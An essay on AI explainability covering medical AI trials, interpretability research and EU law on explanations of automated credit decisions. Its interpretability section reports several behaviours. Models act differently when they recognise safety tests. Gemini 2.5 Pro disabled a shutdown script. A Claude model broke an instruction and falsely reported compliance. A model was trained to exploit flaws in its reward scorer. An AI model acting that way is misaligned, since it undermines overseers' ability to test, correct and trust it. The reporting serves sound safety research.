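In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine can often do without explanations of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because experience showed that it did. Theories about how diseases work are often incomplete, and treatments that made sense in theory have turned out not to help. London concludes that careful testing is a better reason to use a diagnostic system than a plausible account of how it works. He also warns that demanding explanations could make systems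 less accurate and keep useful ones from patients. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* comes close to this view, arguing that trust should rest on performance and that real-world evaluations will be the most convincing basis for that trust.

London seems right that a plausible explanation can't replace testing, but doctors who use an accurate model won't necessarily make accurate decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

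Doctors can also make mistakes by following a model's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who believed that an AI product was suggesting how to rate mammograms. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers made the suggestions wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, which is probably more often than a hospital would tolerate. Still, London's argument depends on testing doctors as they use the system and finding that they do as well without explanations as with them.

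The comparison with aspirin has another weakness. Aspirin is the same drug in every hospital, but a model may depend on something specific to the hospital that supplied its training data, such as the marks its scanner leaves on images. Such a model could pass every test there and fail elsewhere. Testing in several hospitals would reveal the failure, and an explanation might reveal the cause before anyone was harmed.

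Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam accept that explanations can help developers and auditors in this way, but in 2021 they called it a "false hope" that current methods can reassure a doctor about an individual patient. One reason is that a doctor has to guess what the model responded to in the highlighted part of a heatmap. They recommend thorough testing instead, on data from where the model was built and from elsewhere. If they are right, explanations will not help doctors tell right outputs from wrong ones for the patient in front of them. The results with neurosurgeons fit this prediction, but Senoner's results with radiologists are evidence against it.

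Hatherley and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations, although they only approximate what a model does, can improve accuracy, help doctors predict how a model's output would change with its input, and help them justify their decisions. They add the common defence that human explanations are imperfect too. Medicine relies on doctors' explanations even though these can be biased or make people overconfident.

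For their claim about accuracy, Hatherley and colleagues rely mainly on Senoner's experiment, and they acknowledge that more research is needed on when explanations help. To strengthen the case, other researchers would have to find similar gains while keeping the model's accuracy the same in every group, and show that the gains came partly from doctors overruling wrong outputs. On justification, Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining post-hoc explanations with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it fails. London could accept the use of all that information, so their suggestion does little to show that post-hoc explanations are also needed.

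Overreliance on AI is a real problem, and proposed ways to reduce it include making doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. But a hospital could take this precaution with a system that gives no explanations, so an experiment would have to test the precaution and the explanation separately to show which one had helped.

In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) argue that, as well as improving accuracy, medical explanations should support intervention, suit the person receiving them, and be tested to see whether the trust they create is justified. The kind of causal information doctors need can vary. In an emergency, they look for a cause they can change immediately, while in preventive medicine they look for earlier causes, such as diet and inherited risk.

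Mattioli and Pelillo prefer a system that alters a chest X-ray just enough to change the model's diagnosis of pneumonia to one that produces heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 118 people in which such altered images did better than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, so the study cannot show that doctors would make better diagnoses with these images.

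An altered X-ray also supports intervention in a limited sense, by showing what would change the model's output. This is useful for checking the model, but it does not show what would change the patient's illness, because editing an image does not affect the patient. To choose a treatment, doctors need causal knowledge about patients, much as Ana needed to know how a second job would affect her debts. Evidence for Mattioli and Pelillo's position would have to show that doctors choose treatments better, or catch more of a model's errors, when explanations identify causes than when they are merely convincing.

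One experiment could test several of these positions. Researchers would give three groups of doctors the same diagnoses from a model, including some wrong ones. The first group would see no explanations, the second would see faithful ones, and the third would see equally plausible ones that did not match the model. If neither kind helped, the result would support London and Ghassemi. If both helped equally, Hatherley and colleagues would be right that explanations can be useful without matching the model. If only the faithful ones helped doctors overrule wrong diagnoses, there would be a practical reason to insist on faithfulness in medicine. None of the medical experiments described here made this comparison.

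## Interpretability research judged by its usefulness

Unlike the doctors in these experiments, interpretability researchers can look inside the models they study. They have also started to judge their work by what it helps people do. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked others in the field to choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI, to try the simplest methods first, and to measure progress on proxy tasks. That month, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) listed this approach as a separate research agenda, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

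### A task that stands in for a goal

The team's main example concerns the possibility that a model may behave well only because it recognises a safety test. The goal, which the team calls a North Star, is to stop future models from acting differently when tested. Nobody can work on this directly because those models don't exist yet, so the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model that acts differently when it recognises a test. A proxy task is good if success would make the researchers more confident that they were getting closer to the North Star.

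Anthropic faced this problem with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, on a prompt that implied a test and one that implied a real user. The difference between the two sets of activations is called a steering vector. When the team subtracted this vector during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

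Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, admires this result partly because the method was so crude. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he contrasts it with years of work towards near-complete understanding, which did not help here. The result suggests that Sonnet's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the tests. But subtracting the vector could also have made the model behave worse for some other reason, and his team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One check is to subtract other vectors of the same size and see whether the rate rises as much.

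Sometimes the simplest method is to read what the model writes. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before finishing. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, so the team added a sentence giving shutdown priority. The model then always complied.

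### Why the team left reverse-engineering

One of the team's reasons is that models now do things worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested, and do them over long chains of reasoning that existing techniques struggle to handle. The other is disappointment with attempts to reverse-engineer networks. For example, when researchers disable part of a network, the rest often compensates, so the experiment may not reveal what that part did. The team doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time, and it doesn't want everyone to stop trying.

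Much of the disappointment concerns sparse autoencoders, which the team spent most of 2024 studying. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, stands for a concept a person could recognise, such as "mentions of living rooms". Researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately a few latents could reproduce the original activations. The team improved this accuracy but could not say what the improvement meant for anyone's understanding of the network.

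In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead tried a practical task, probing. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property of a text from a network's activations. The usual kind, much like the loan model, compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and trained probes to answer them from either the raw activations or the latents.

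For each question, they picked whichever method did best on validation data, first without the latent probes and then with them. The latent probes did best on 14 of the 113 questions, but adding them made average performance on fresh data slightly worse. The researchers had expected latents to help most when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no average improvement in any of these conditions. Ordinary probes often did better when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline, a simpler method to compare against.

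Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team, reported similar results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on requests from other sources, some disguised in new ways to get past a model's safeguards. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Probe | On familiar kinds of request | On new kinds |
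|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One latent | failed to fit even the training data | much worse than the ordinary probe |
| About 20 latents | nearly perfect | distinctly worse than the ordinary probe |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, by up to 0.048 on new kinds of request, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

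These results don't show that the labels on the latents are false. As Smith and colleagues point out, "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts a network uses, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not isolate it. The ordinary probe's near-perfect score shows that the activations carry information about harm, but it doesn't explain the network, because it doesn't show that this information affects whether the network refuses.

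Latents did help Smith and colleagues in one way, by exposing a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They fixed the data, which helped the ordinary probes too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws with simpler methods. Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

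### Discovery, understanding and a shared metric

One commenter on the team's post objected that important discoveries rarely come from this kind of planning. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them, and a rule that work should prove useful within ten years might have led them to study something else. The team accepts that undirected curiosity has sometimes been very fruitful and that part of the field should follow it. But it thinks researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, and can easily spend months on a question that leads nowhere. It recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would validate the findings.

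The objection is strongest against choosing topics by their expected payoff. It is weaker against using proxy tasks as a check, because the team lets a project about understanding use any prediction that could turn out wrong as its check, and Newton's theory made many such predictions. The two-week target is harder to defend. Darwin worked on natural selection for about twenty years before publishing, and Lindsey's team, which produced the Sonnet result, uses tasks mainly to confirm findings at the end.

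The blogger yogesh raises a different worry in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026). Studying a network's internals takes more effort than prompting it, but a proxy task scores both on the same metric. Researchers then continue the work that improves the metric, and learning something about the network no longer counts as a separate achievement.

Suppose the lender wants its three-unit network to make fewer mistaken refusals. One engineer spends a month finding out that the network stores debt twice. Another spends an afternoon lowering the threshold from 20 to 18 and does slightly better on the metric. Judged by that metric, the second engineer's work is more useful, although it never shows the lender how its network works.

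The Google DeepMind team would probably reply that the second engineer should win if the lender only wants fewer mistakes. The team also points out that a proxy task can require understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other groups tried to discover it. But the DeepMind team concedes that these groups had the training data, and that some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate search for the documents that revealed the goal. So even this task could be solved without much understanding of the network.

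Metrics can also stop tracking what people care about. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly endorses the strategy, describes this as the main risk. Its example is a lie detector that only works when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every lie that a model planned more carefully.

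### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal a few days after the team's announcement. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares shallow methods to fixing software by toggling settings until it works. The fix may hold, but nobody knows when it will fail. Future AI may differ greatly from current models, and a developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

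Gao also argues that progress on the ambitious programme can be measured. Researchers can replace a network's activations with the values their explanation predicts, or disable everything outside the circuit thought to produce a behaviour, and check whether the network still performs as well. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and have plenty of room to improve.

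Gao thinks explanations are improving. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words and have 64 channels each. His own group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work, because the group trained new networks to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 study explained an existing one. Gao acknowledges this difference but expects that the techniques could be extended to existing models.

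One reader replied that full understanding is impossible, because a network contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind, and the answer to even one question could depend on hidden structure elsewhere. The reader saw little reason to call the programme ambitious instead of pragmatic if Gao would settle for well-supported partial answers. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that using a detector gives models an incentive to hide what it detects, whereas someone who understood the network might be able to remove the cause.

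Anthropic pursues both approaches. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants understanding for reasons beyond any particular safety task. For example, he says that AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that the patterns it finds often give biologists no insight. He also says that opacity makes it harder to judge whether an AI system is sentient. Gao counts Anthropic's circuit tracing in its largest models as ambitious work that gives up some rigour for scale. Anthropic also produced the steering vector that Nanda admires.

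### Putting activations into words

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a tool that is very useful by some measures but often says things that are false. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, measured by

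fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

Suppose an activation held only Ana's income, 40, and her debt, 15. The verbaliser writes "a nurse with a modest income and fairly heavy debts", and the reconstructor turns this into 42 and 14. The squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. Guessing the average applicant would give an error of about 38.7, so the description removes about 87% of that error. But nothing in the activation indicates that Ana is a nurse, and if the reconstructor ignores the word "nurse", deleting it would not change the score.

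The real tool reaches 0.6 to 0.8 on this measure. Before the main training, the researchers teach the verbaliser to imitate summaries in which another model guesses what a language model would be thinking about as it reads a text. Without this step, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved, but the researchers admit that the step introduces unknown biases. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French makes reconstruction only slightly worse, so they do not seem to contain a hidden code.

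Even so, the verbaliser makes false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and further training does not lower that rate. It is more reliable about themes than about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, it correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to be useful for checking individual claims.

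A later paper, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, reports that most names in the descriptions of one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, were false, and that adding a reward for fact-checked names made the descriptions more accurate about the text. The reward changed the wording but hardly affected which part of the activation the reconstructor recovered, so the more accurate descriptions were not necessarily more faithful to the network.

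An implausible description of a network could also be accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a verbaliser that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong about the network as well as the text, but the network might be representing dogs for some reason. The paper therefore calls such a description implausible rather than false.

### When success supports an explanation

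Success on a task is evidence for an explanation only if the task would probably have failed had the explanation been false. In terms of probability,

odds after success = odds before × P(success if true) / P(success if false)

In Ana's case, the reconstruction succeeds equally well whether or not she is a nurse, so the ratio is 1 and the success is no evidence about her job.

Anthropic's best case does much better by this standard. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions indicated that the model had treated the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. The researchers guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, then looked for such data and found it. They would have had little reason to expect this if the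 descriptions had been made up. But someone might have made the same guess from the strange replies alone, so the discovery is stronger evidence that the explanation is right than that the verbaliser was needed.

Claims about what a model is thinking are harder to check. In a transcript from its training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its program saying it had used none. The verbaliser described this as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about misleading one. The description is plausible, but the macro and the false line don't confirm it, because they would be there whatever the model's reasons were.

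Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested a simpler case by changing the model's supposed thought. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the verbaliser's description did. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, which suggests that the description had something to do with how the model chose. But the behaviour is brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce the original effect through Anthropic's public interface.

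They also used the verbaliser to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. It flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. These results fit the claim that the model recognised the tests. But the verbaliser might instead be the one inferring a test from text that looks like one, which would produce much the same pattern.

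*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had raised this concern about similar earlier tools. It found that a model could do well on a commonly used test without access to the network's internals, and that the descriptions often reflected information from the verbaliser instead of the network.

The same concern applies to the tool's most impressive success. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents describing an Oxford study. AI agents had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. With the verbaliser, they could succeed even without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

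For yogesh, the verbaliser is an example of the trap, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. The audit shows that the verbaliser can still be useful. But it began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the Oxford study and could have mentioned the study from memory, whatever the activation contained. However, verbalisers trained on a later layer of the network did not bring up the scoring system, which is some evidence that the activations matter.

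A better test would give the verbaliser activations from Haiku 3.5 before it was trained on the invented documents. If the verbaliser still mentioned the study, the agents would have found the right answer without learning what the model was computing when it added the chocolate.

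## Trade-offs between faithfulness and simplicity, and how the law handles them

The verbaliser reduces thousands of numbers to a few short paragraphs, and anyone who explains a large model has to shorten it somehow, because nobody could take in a complete description. Schuster and Boge describe this as a trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness. They quote the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who treats it as a minimisation problem. The best explanation is the one with the lowest value of

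error + weight × size

The error is how far the explanation differs from the model, and the size is how complicated the explanation is. The weight is how much extra error we would accept to make the explanation one unit smaller.

For the loan model, we can measure an explanation's size by the number of features it uses, and its error by the share of the six applicants it gets wrong.

| Explanation | Error | Size | Total at weight 0.1 | At 0.25 | At 0.4 |
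|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| "Refuse if debt exceeds 10" | 1/6 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| "Always refuse" | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The scoring rule has the lowest total at weights below 1/6, the debt rule between 1/6 and 1/3, and "always refuse" above 1/3.

The last column is suspect because "always approve", which gets Ana's own result wrong, ties with "always refuse". Both are wrong about three applicants and use no features, and the error is an average over all the applicants. Counting only Ana's result would be worse, since "always refuse" would then have no error and no size, making it best at every weight. The error has to include what would have happened to Ana with other figures, as Woodward's conditions also require.

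### Who sets the weight

Søgaard's formula does not specify the weight. Schuster and Boge say that the right level of abstraction depends on the context. Researchers debugging a model need more faithful information, while a user deciding whether to trust a prediction would generally do better with something easier to grasp. The claim about users is doubtful, because a loan officer who had learned only the debt rule would think the model had made a mistake when it approved Cleo.

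People's interests also differ. A lender that sets the weight itself has a reason to set it high, because short letters cost little to produce and reveal little. Ana would want a low weight, because she has to decide how much debt to repay.

Which explanation is best also depends on how we measure size. If we count comparisons instead of features, the scoring rule and the debt rule are the same size, because each compares one number with a threshold. The debt rule would then not be the best explanation at any weight.

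Even after we settle the weight and the measure, the formula doesn't account for whether the explanation answers the question. Suppose Ana asks why the model refused her and not Cleo, who has the same debt. The answer is Ana's income, which the debt rule doesn't mention. The formula gives the debt rule the same total whether Ana asks about Cleo or about Ben.

### The explanation game

In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi add relevance as a third measure. They imagine a game between Alice, who wants to know why a model produced a certain output, and Bob, who can run the model as often as he likes.

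1. Alice says which result she expected instead, what terms she wants the explanation in, which causes she suspects, and what she might do next.
2. Bob runs the model on many inputs and fits a simpler model to the results, in Alice's terms.
3. Alice asks what-if questions about Bob's model until she can predict the answers herself.
4. She updates her beliefs about the causes and picks the action with the highest expected benefit.

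Accuracy is how well Bob's model matches the original. Simplicity is how well Alice can predict Bob's model. This is a better measure than the number of features because it depends on what she has learned. Relevance is the expected benefit of the action she picks.

The first step already goes beyond some common methods. Watson and Floridi criticize LIME and SHAP for explaining why an output differs from the average, which treats average outputs as needing no explanation. Someone with an average credit score, for example, might reasonably ask why it wasn't better.

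Alice and Bob look for explanations that they cannot improve on one measure without making them worse on another. The set of these explanations is called a Pareto frontier. If we use only error and size, all three explanations in the table above are on the frontier for the loan model. "Refuse if income is below 40" is not on it, because it uses one feature, as the debt rule does, but gets two applicants wrong instead of one. Alice can choose from the frontier without anyone fixing a weight in advance, but she may find that nothing on it is good enough.

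The players are almost certain to reach the frontier if their models are not too flexible, if they can determine the effect of every change Alice asks about, and if Alice is perfectly rational. No real applicant is perfectly rational, but Watson and Floridi reply that idealisation is useful in theory and that "Alice" could be a group of people with software. That fairly describes a regulator, but not an applicant reading a letter at home.

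Watson and Floridi's main example is a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy, in a place where the law bans discrimination by race but not by wealth. The bank refuses a poor black woman and tells her that the reason was her finances. This is true in the sense that she would have got the loan if she had been wealthy. But she would also have got it if she had been white, and the bank does not mention this. They call this problem counterfactual eclipse.

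Accuracy and simplicity cannot separate the two explanations. There are four kinds of applicant, and "the bank lends to the wealthy" is wrong about one of them (poor white applicants), while "the bank lends to white people" is also wrong about one (wealthy black applicants). Each uses one feature. To measure relevance, Watson and Floridi suppose that suing the bank is worth 5 to her if the cause was race and −1 if it was wealth, and that she will be 90% sure of whichever cause she hears about. The expected value of suing is then

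told "wealth": 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4

told "race": 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4

In the first case she does nothing, which is worth 0, and in the second she sues. So the explanation that mentions race is better on relevance and no worse on the other two measures.

The bank's letter is even more harmful than this comparison suggests. Before she heard anything, she thought the two causes equally likely, so suing had an expected value of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = 2. Because of the letter, she would not bring a lawsuit she would otherwise have brought.

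But this measure of relevance also gives higher scores to explanations that bring good news. Suppose another bank really looked only at wealth. A truthful explanation would keep her from filing a hopeless lawsuit but score 0 for relevance, while a false one that blamed race would score 4.4 if she believed it as firmly. The game gives her some protection because Bob has to report how often his model is wrong, but lenders' letters seldom include an error rate. A better measure would compare, given the real cause, what she does after the explanation with what she would have done without it.

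The bad bank could also have said "We lend to people who are white or wealthy," which is never wrong and is hardly longer than either explanation. The bank had a reason to conceal its rule, but the rule was simple enough to explain.

### Two ways to combine truth and usefulness

One way to reconcile causal depth with usefulness is to select, from the true statements about what causes the model's behaviour, those that answer the user's question.

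The bad bank example shows a problem with this division of labour. The bank's letter cited a real cause, and wealth would have been the right answer if the applicant had asked only what she could change before applying again. But people don't always know enough to ask the question that matters to them, so the division of labour also needs a rule about what an explanation may not leave out.

Another difficulty is that a question does not always select among facts about the applicant. Räz argues that not all explanations are contrastive, and that contrasts can concern models and data as well as inputs. If another lender approves Ana on the same figures, she may ask why this lender's model refused her when the other did not. Her income and debt are the same in both cases, so the answer is about the two models. This complicates the division of labour but does not refute it, because how each model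 treats her figures is still a causal matter.

The alternative is pluralism, which holds that each of Yao's four kinds of explanation has its own standard. The kinds differ in whether they concern the mechanism or its social setting, and in whether they cover a particular case or a general pattern.

| Kind | Example for the loan model | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | The steps from Ana's figures to a score of 10 | It matches what the model computed |
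| Expectation | "More debt always lowers the score" | It holds across cases |
| Explication | A letter to Ana | She understands it |
| Role | Why the lender lets a model decide, and who checks it | The model's use fits what society expects of a lender |

Yao compares this to asking about a wrong prescription. Learning that the person who wrote it is a doctor helps us find out whether she was allowed to write it, but not what went wrong.

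Like explanatory pragmatism, this seems to let an explainer choose the easiest standard, so the lender could defend even the letter about Ana's eight months in her job. Yao anticipates the problem and says that explications must rest on accurate diagnostic explanations. That is sensible, but it makes truth about the mechanism a standard for more than one of the four kinds. For explanations addressed to users, pluralism then comes close to the division of labour.

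Pluralism is still useful for role explanations, because no fact about a model's weights shows whether a lender should let the model decide on loans. Yao compares this to an air crash, where investigators start with the flight recorder but also need to know about the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations. Schuster and Boge defend a different pluralism, in which even a single output can have several good explanations and the context determines which is preferable. They still require trustworthy explanations to reflect the processes that produced the output.

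### What the Court of Justice requires

European law has had to combine truth and usefulness in practice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people subject to a fully automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Watson and Floridi wrote their paper, legal scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, but in February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that it does.

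In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, by automated means, as not creditworthy. The agency later told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled that this information was insufficient. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, a second court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

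The judges began with the word "meaningful". In its place, the Dutch version of the GDPR uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant", and the Polish one for "important", while the English and German words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so a company cannot pick the one that suits it.

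They then set two kinds of requirements. The first concerns truth. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. If CK's real profile differed from the result the agency sent her, the agency has to explain how it arrived at the real one, and it cannot meet this duty by describing a calculation it did not use.

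To be intelligible, the explanation must be concise and easily accessible. A company cannot just hand over a complex mathematical formula or describe every step in detail. The list of weights that Erasmus and colleagues defended as an explanation would therefore fail, however accurate it was. A model's complexity also does not excuse the company from explaining it.

The Court of Justice ruled out both a short letter that misdescribes the calculation and a complete description that nobody can follow, but it did not choose a weight for Søgaard's formula. It said the purpose of an explanation is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. This resembles the division of labour, but adds a requirement that was missing in the case of the bad bank. A company has to reveal which personal data it used, so a bank that relied on race could not mention only wealth.

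The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had recommended such counterfactuals. Buijsman objects to relying on them alone and cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users generalised from explanations of individual cases, usually incorrectly. If the lender told Ana only that a debt of 10 would have been enough, she could easily conclude that 10 is a fixed limit.

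The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the decision was really based on what the agency told her. Its expert had proposed giving her the scores that the same calculation produced over twelve months. The Court of Justice did not include this in its answer. But if a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally excluded access in such cases, which was incompatible with the GDPR. So Ana might never see the formula, but a judge could compare it with the lender's letter.

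### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

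Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. It therefore matters most when a person makes the decision with help from a model, for example when a loan officer can overrule the score.

| | Truth | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|
| The GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which personal data the company used | Concise and easily accessible, not a bare complex formula or a list of every step |
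| Article 86 of the AI Act | The system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" |

Article 86 focuses more on how the organisation used the model than on the model's calculation. An explanation of that use is partly what Yao calls a role explanation. The article does not contain the phrase "actually applied", but a false account of the system's role would not explain that role.

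It is less clear when anyone can rely on Article 86. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, along with the main duties attached to them. For credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III, both now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which seems to apply from 2 August 2026, the date that the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives for provisions without a date of their own.

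The right in Article 86 formally applies already, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply yet. One could argue that the list in Annex III is enough to identify them. However, the European Parliament and Council also changed the rule for older systems. If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before the postponed rules apply, the Act will generally cover its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. On a plain reading, Ana probably could not use Article 86 against a private lender's existing model today, and perhaps not in 2028 either if the lender never redesigned it. Until courts rule on this, the GDPR is the safer basis for her request.

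### Ana's letter under the ruling

Suppose the lender's model refuses Ana automatically and she asks for an explanation under the GDPR. The explanations the lender might send her would probably fare as follows.

| What the lender sends | True of the model? | Enough under the ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| "You have been in your job for only eight months" | No | No |
| "We refuse anyone whose debt exceeds 10" | No | No |
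| "Your income was too low" | In part | Probably not, because it hides the use of her debt |
| The debt rule, with a warning that it is simplified | Yes | Doubtful, because it does not describe the real calculation |
| "With a debt of 10, you would have got the loan" | Yes | Perhaps, if the lender also says that it used her income |
| The scoring rule in plain words | Yes | Probably |

The letter in the fourth row is the most awkward case. It openly presents the debt rule as a simplification, which is honest and may be the best that some lenders can do. But it states that the rule is "not the calculation we use", while the ruling requires an account of the procedure actually applied.

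This lender can do better, because its formula is not complex:

> We used two figures from your application, your yearly income of 40,000 and your debt of 15,000. We subtract twice the debt from the income and approve the loan if the result is at least 20,000. Yours was 10,000. We would have approved the loan if your debt had been 10,000 or less with the same income, or if your income had been 50,000 or more with the same debt. If both figures change, the same calculation applies.

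Ana can check the sum, dispute either figure and work out what would happen if she took the second job and borrowed for a car. The letter does not include the reason debt counts double, and the ruling probably does not require it, since the official guidelines that the Court of Justice cites call for either the rationale behind a decision or the criteria used to reach it. If a loan officer had made the decision and Article 86 applied, the lender would also have to explain the score's role, for instance that the officer had read the application and followed the model.

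A lender that uses a large neural network could not write the second sentence of that letter. The ruling does not excuse the lender from giving an explanation, but it sets no limit on the error an approximate rule may contain. Read strictly, "actually applied" excludes a surrogate that matches the network 90% of the time.

Such a lender could still run the network on altered versions of Ana's application and report truthfully that a debt of 10,000 would have been enough. This statement can be short and exact however large the network is, because it covers only one change. It leaves out other changes, so Ana would have to ask again about the second job, and Søgaard's formula has no term for these omissions.
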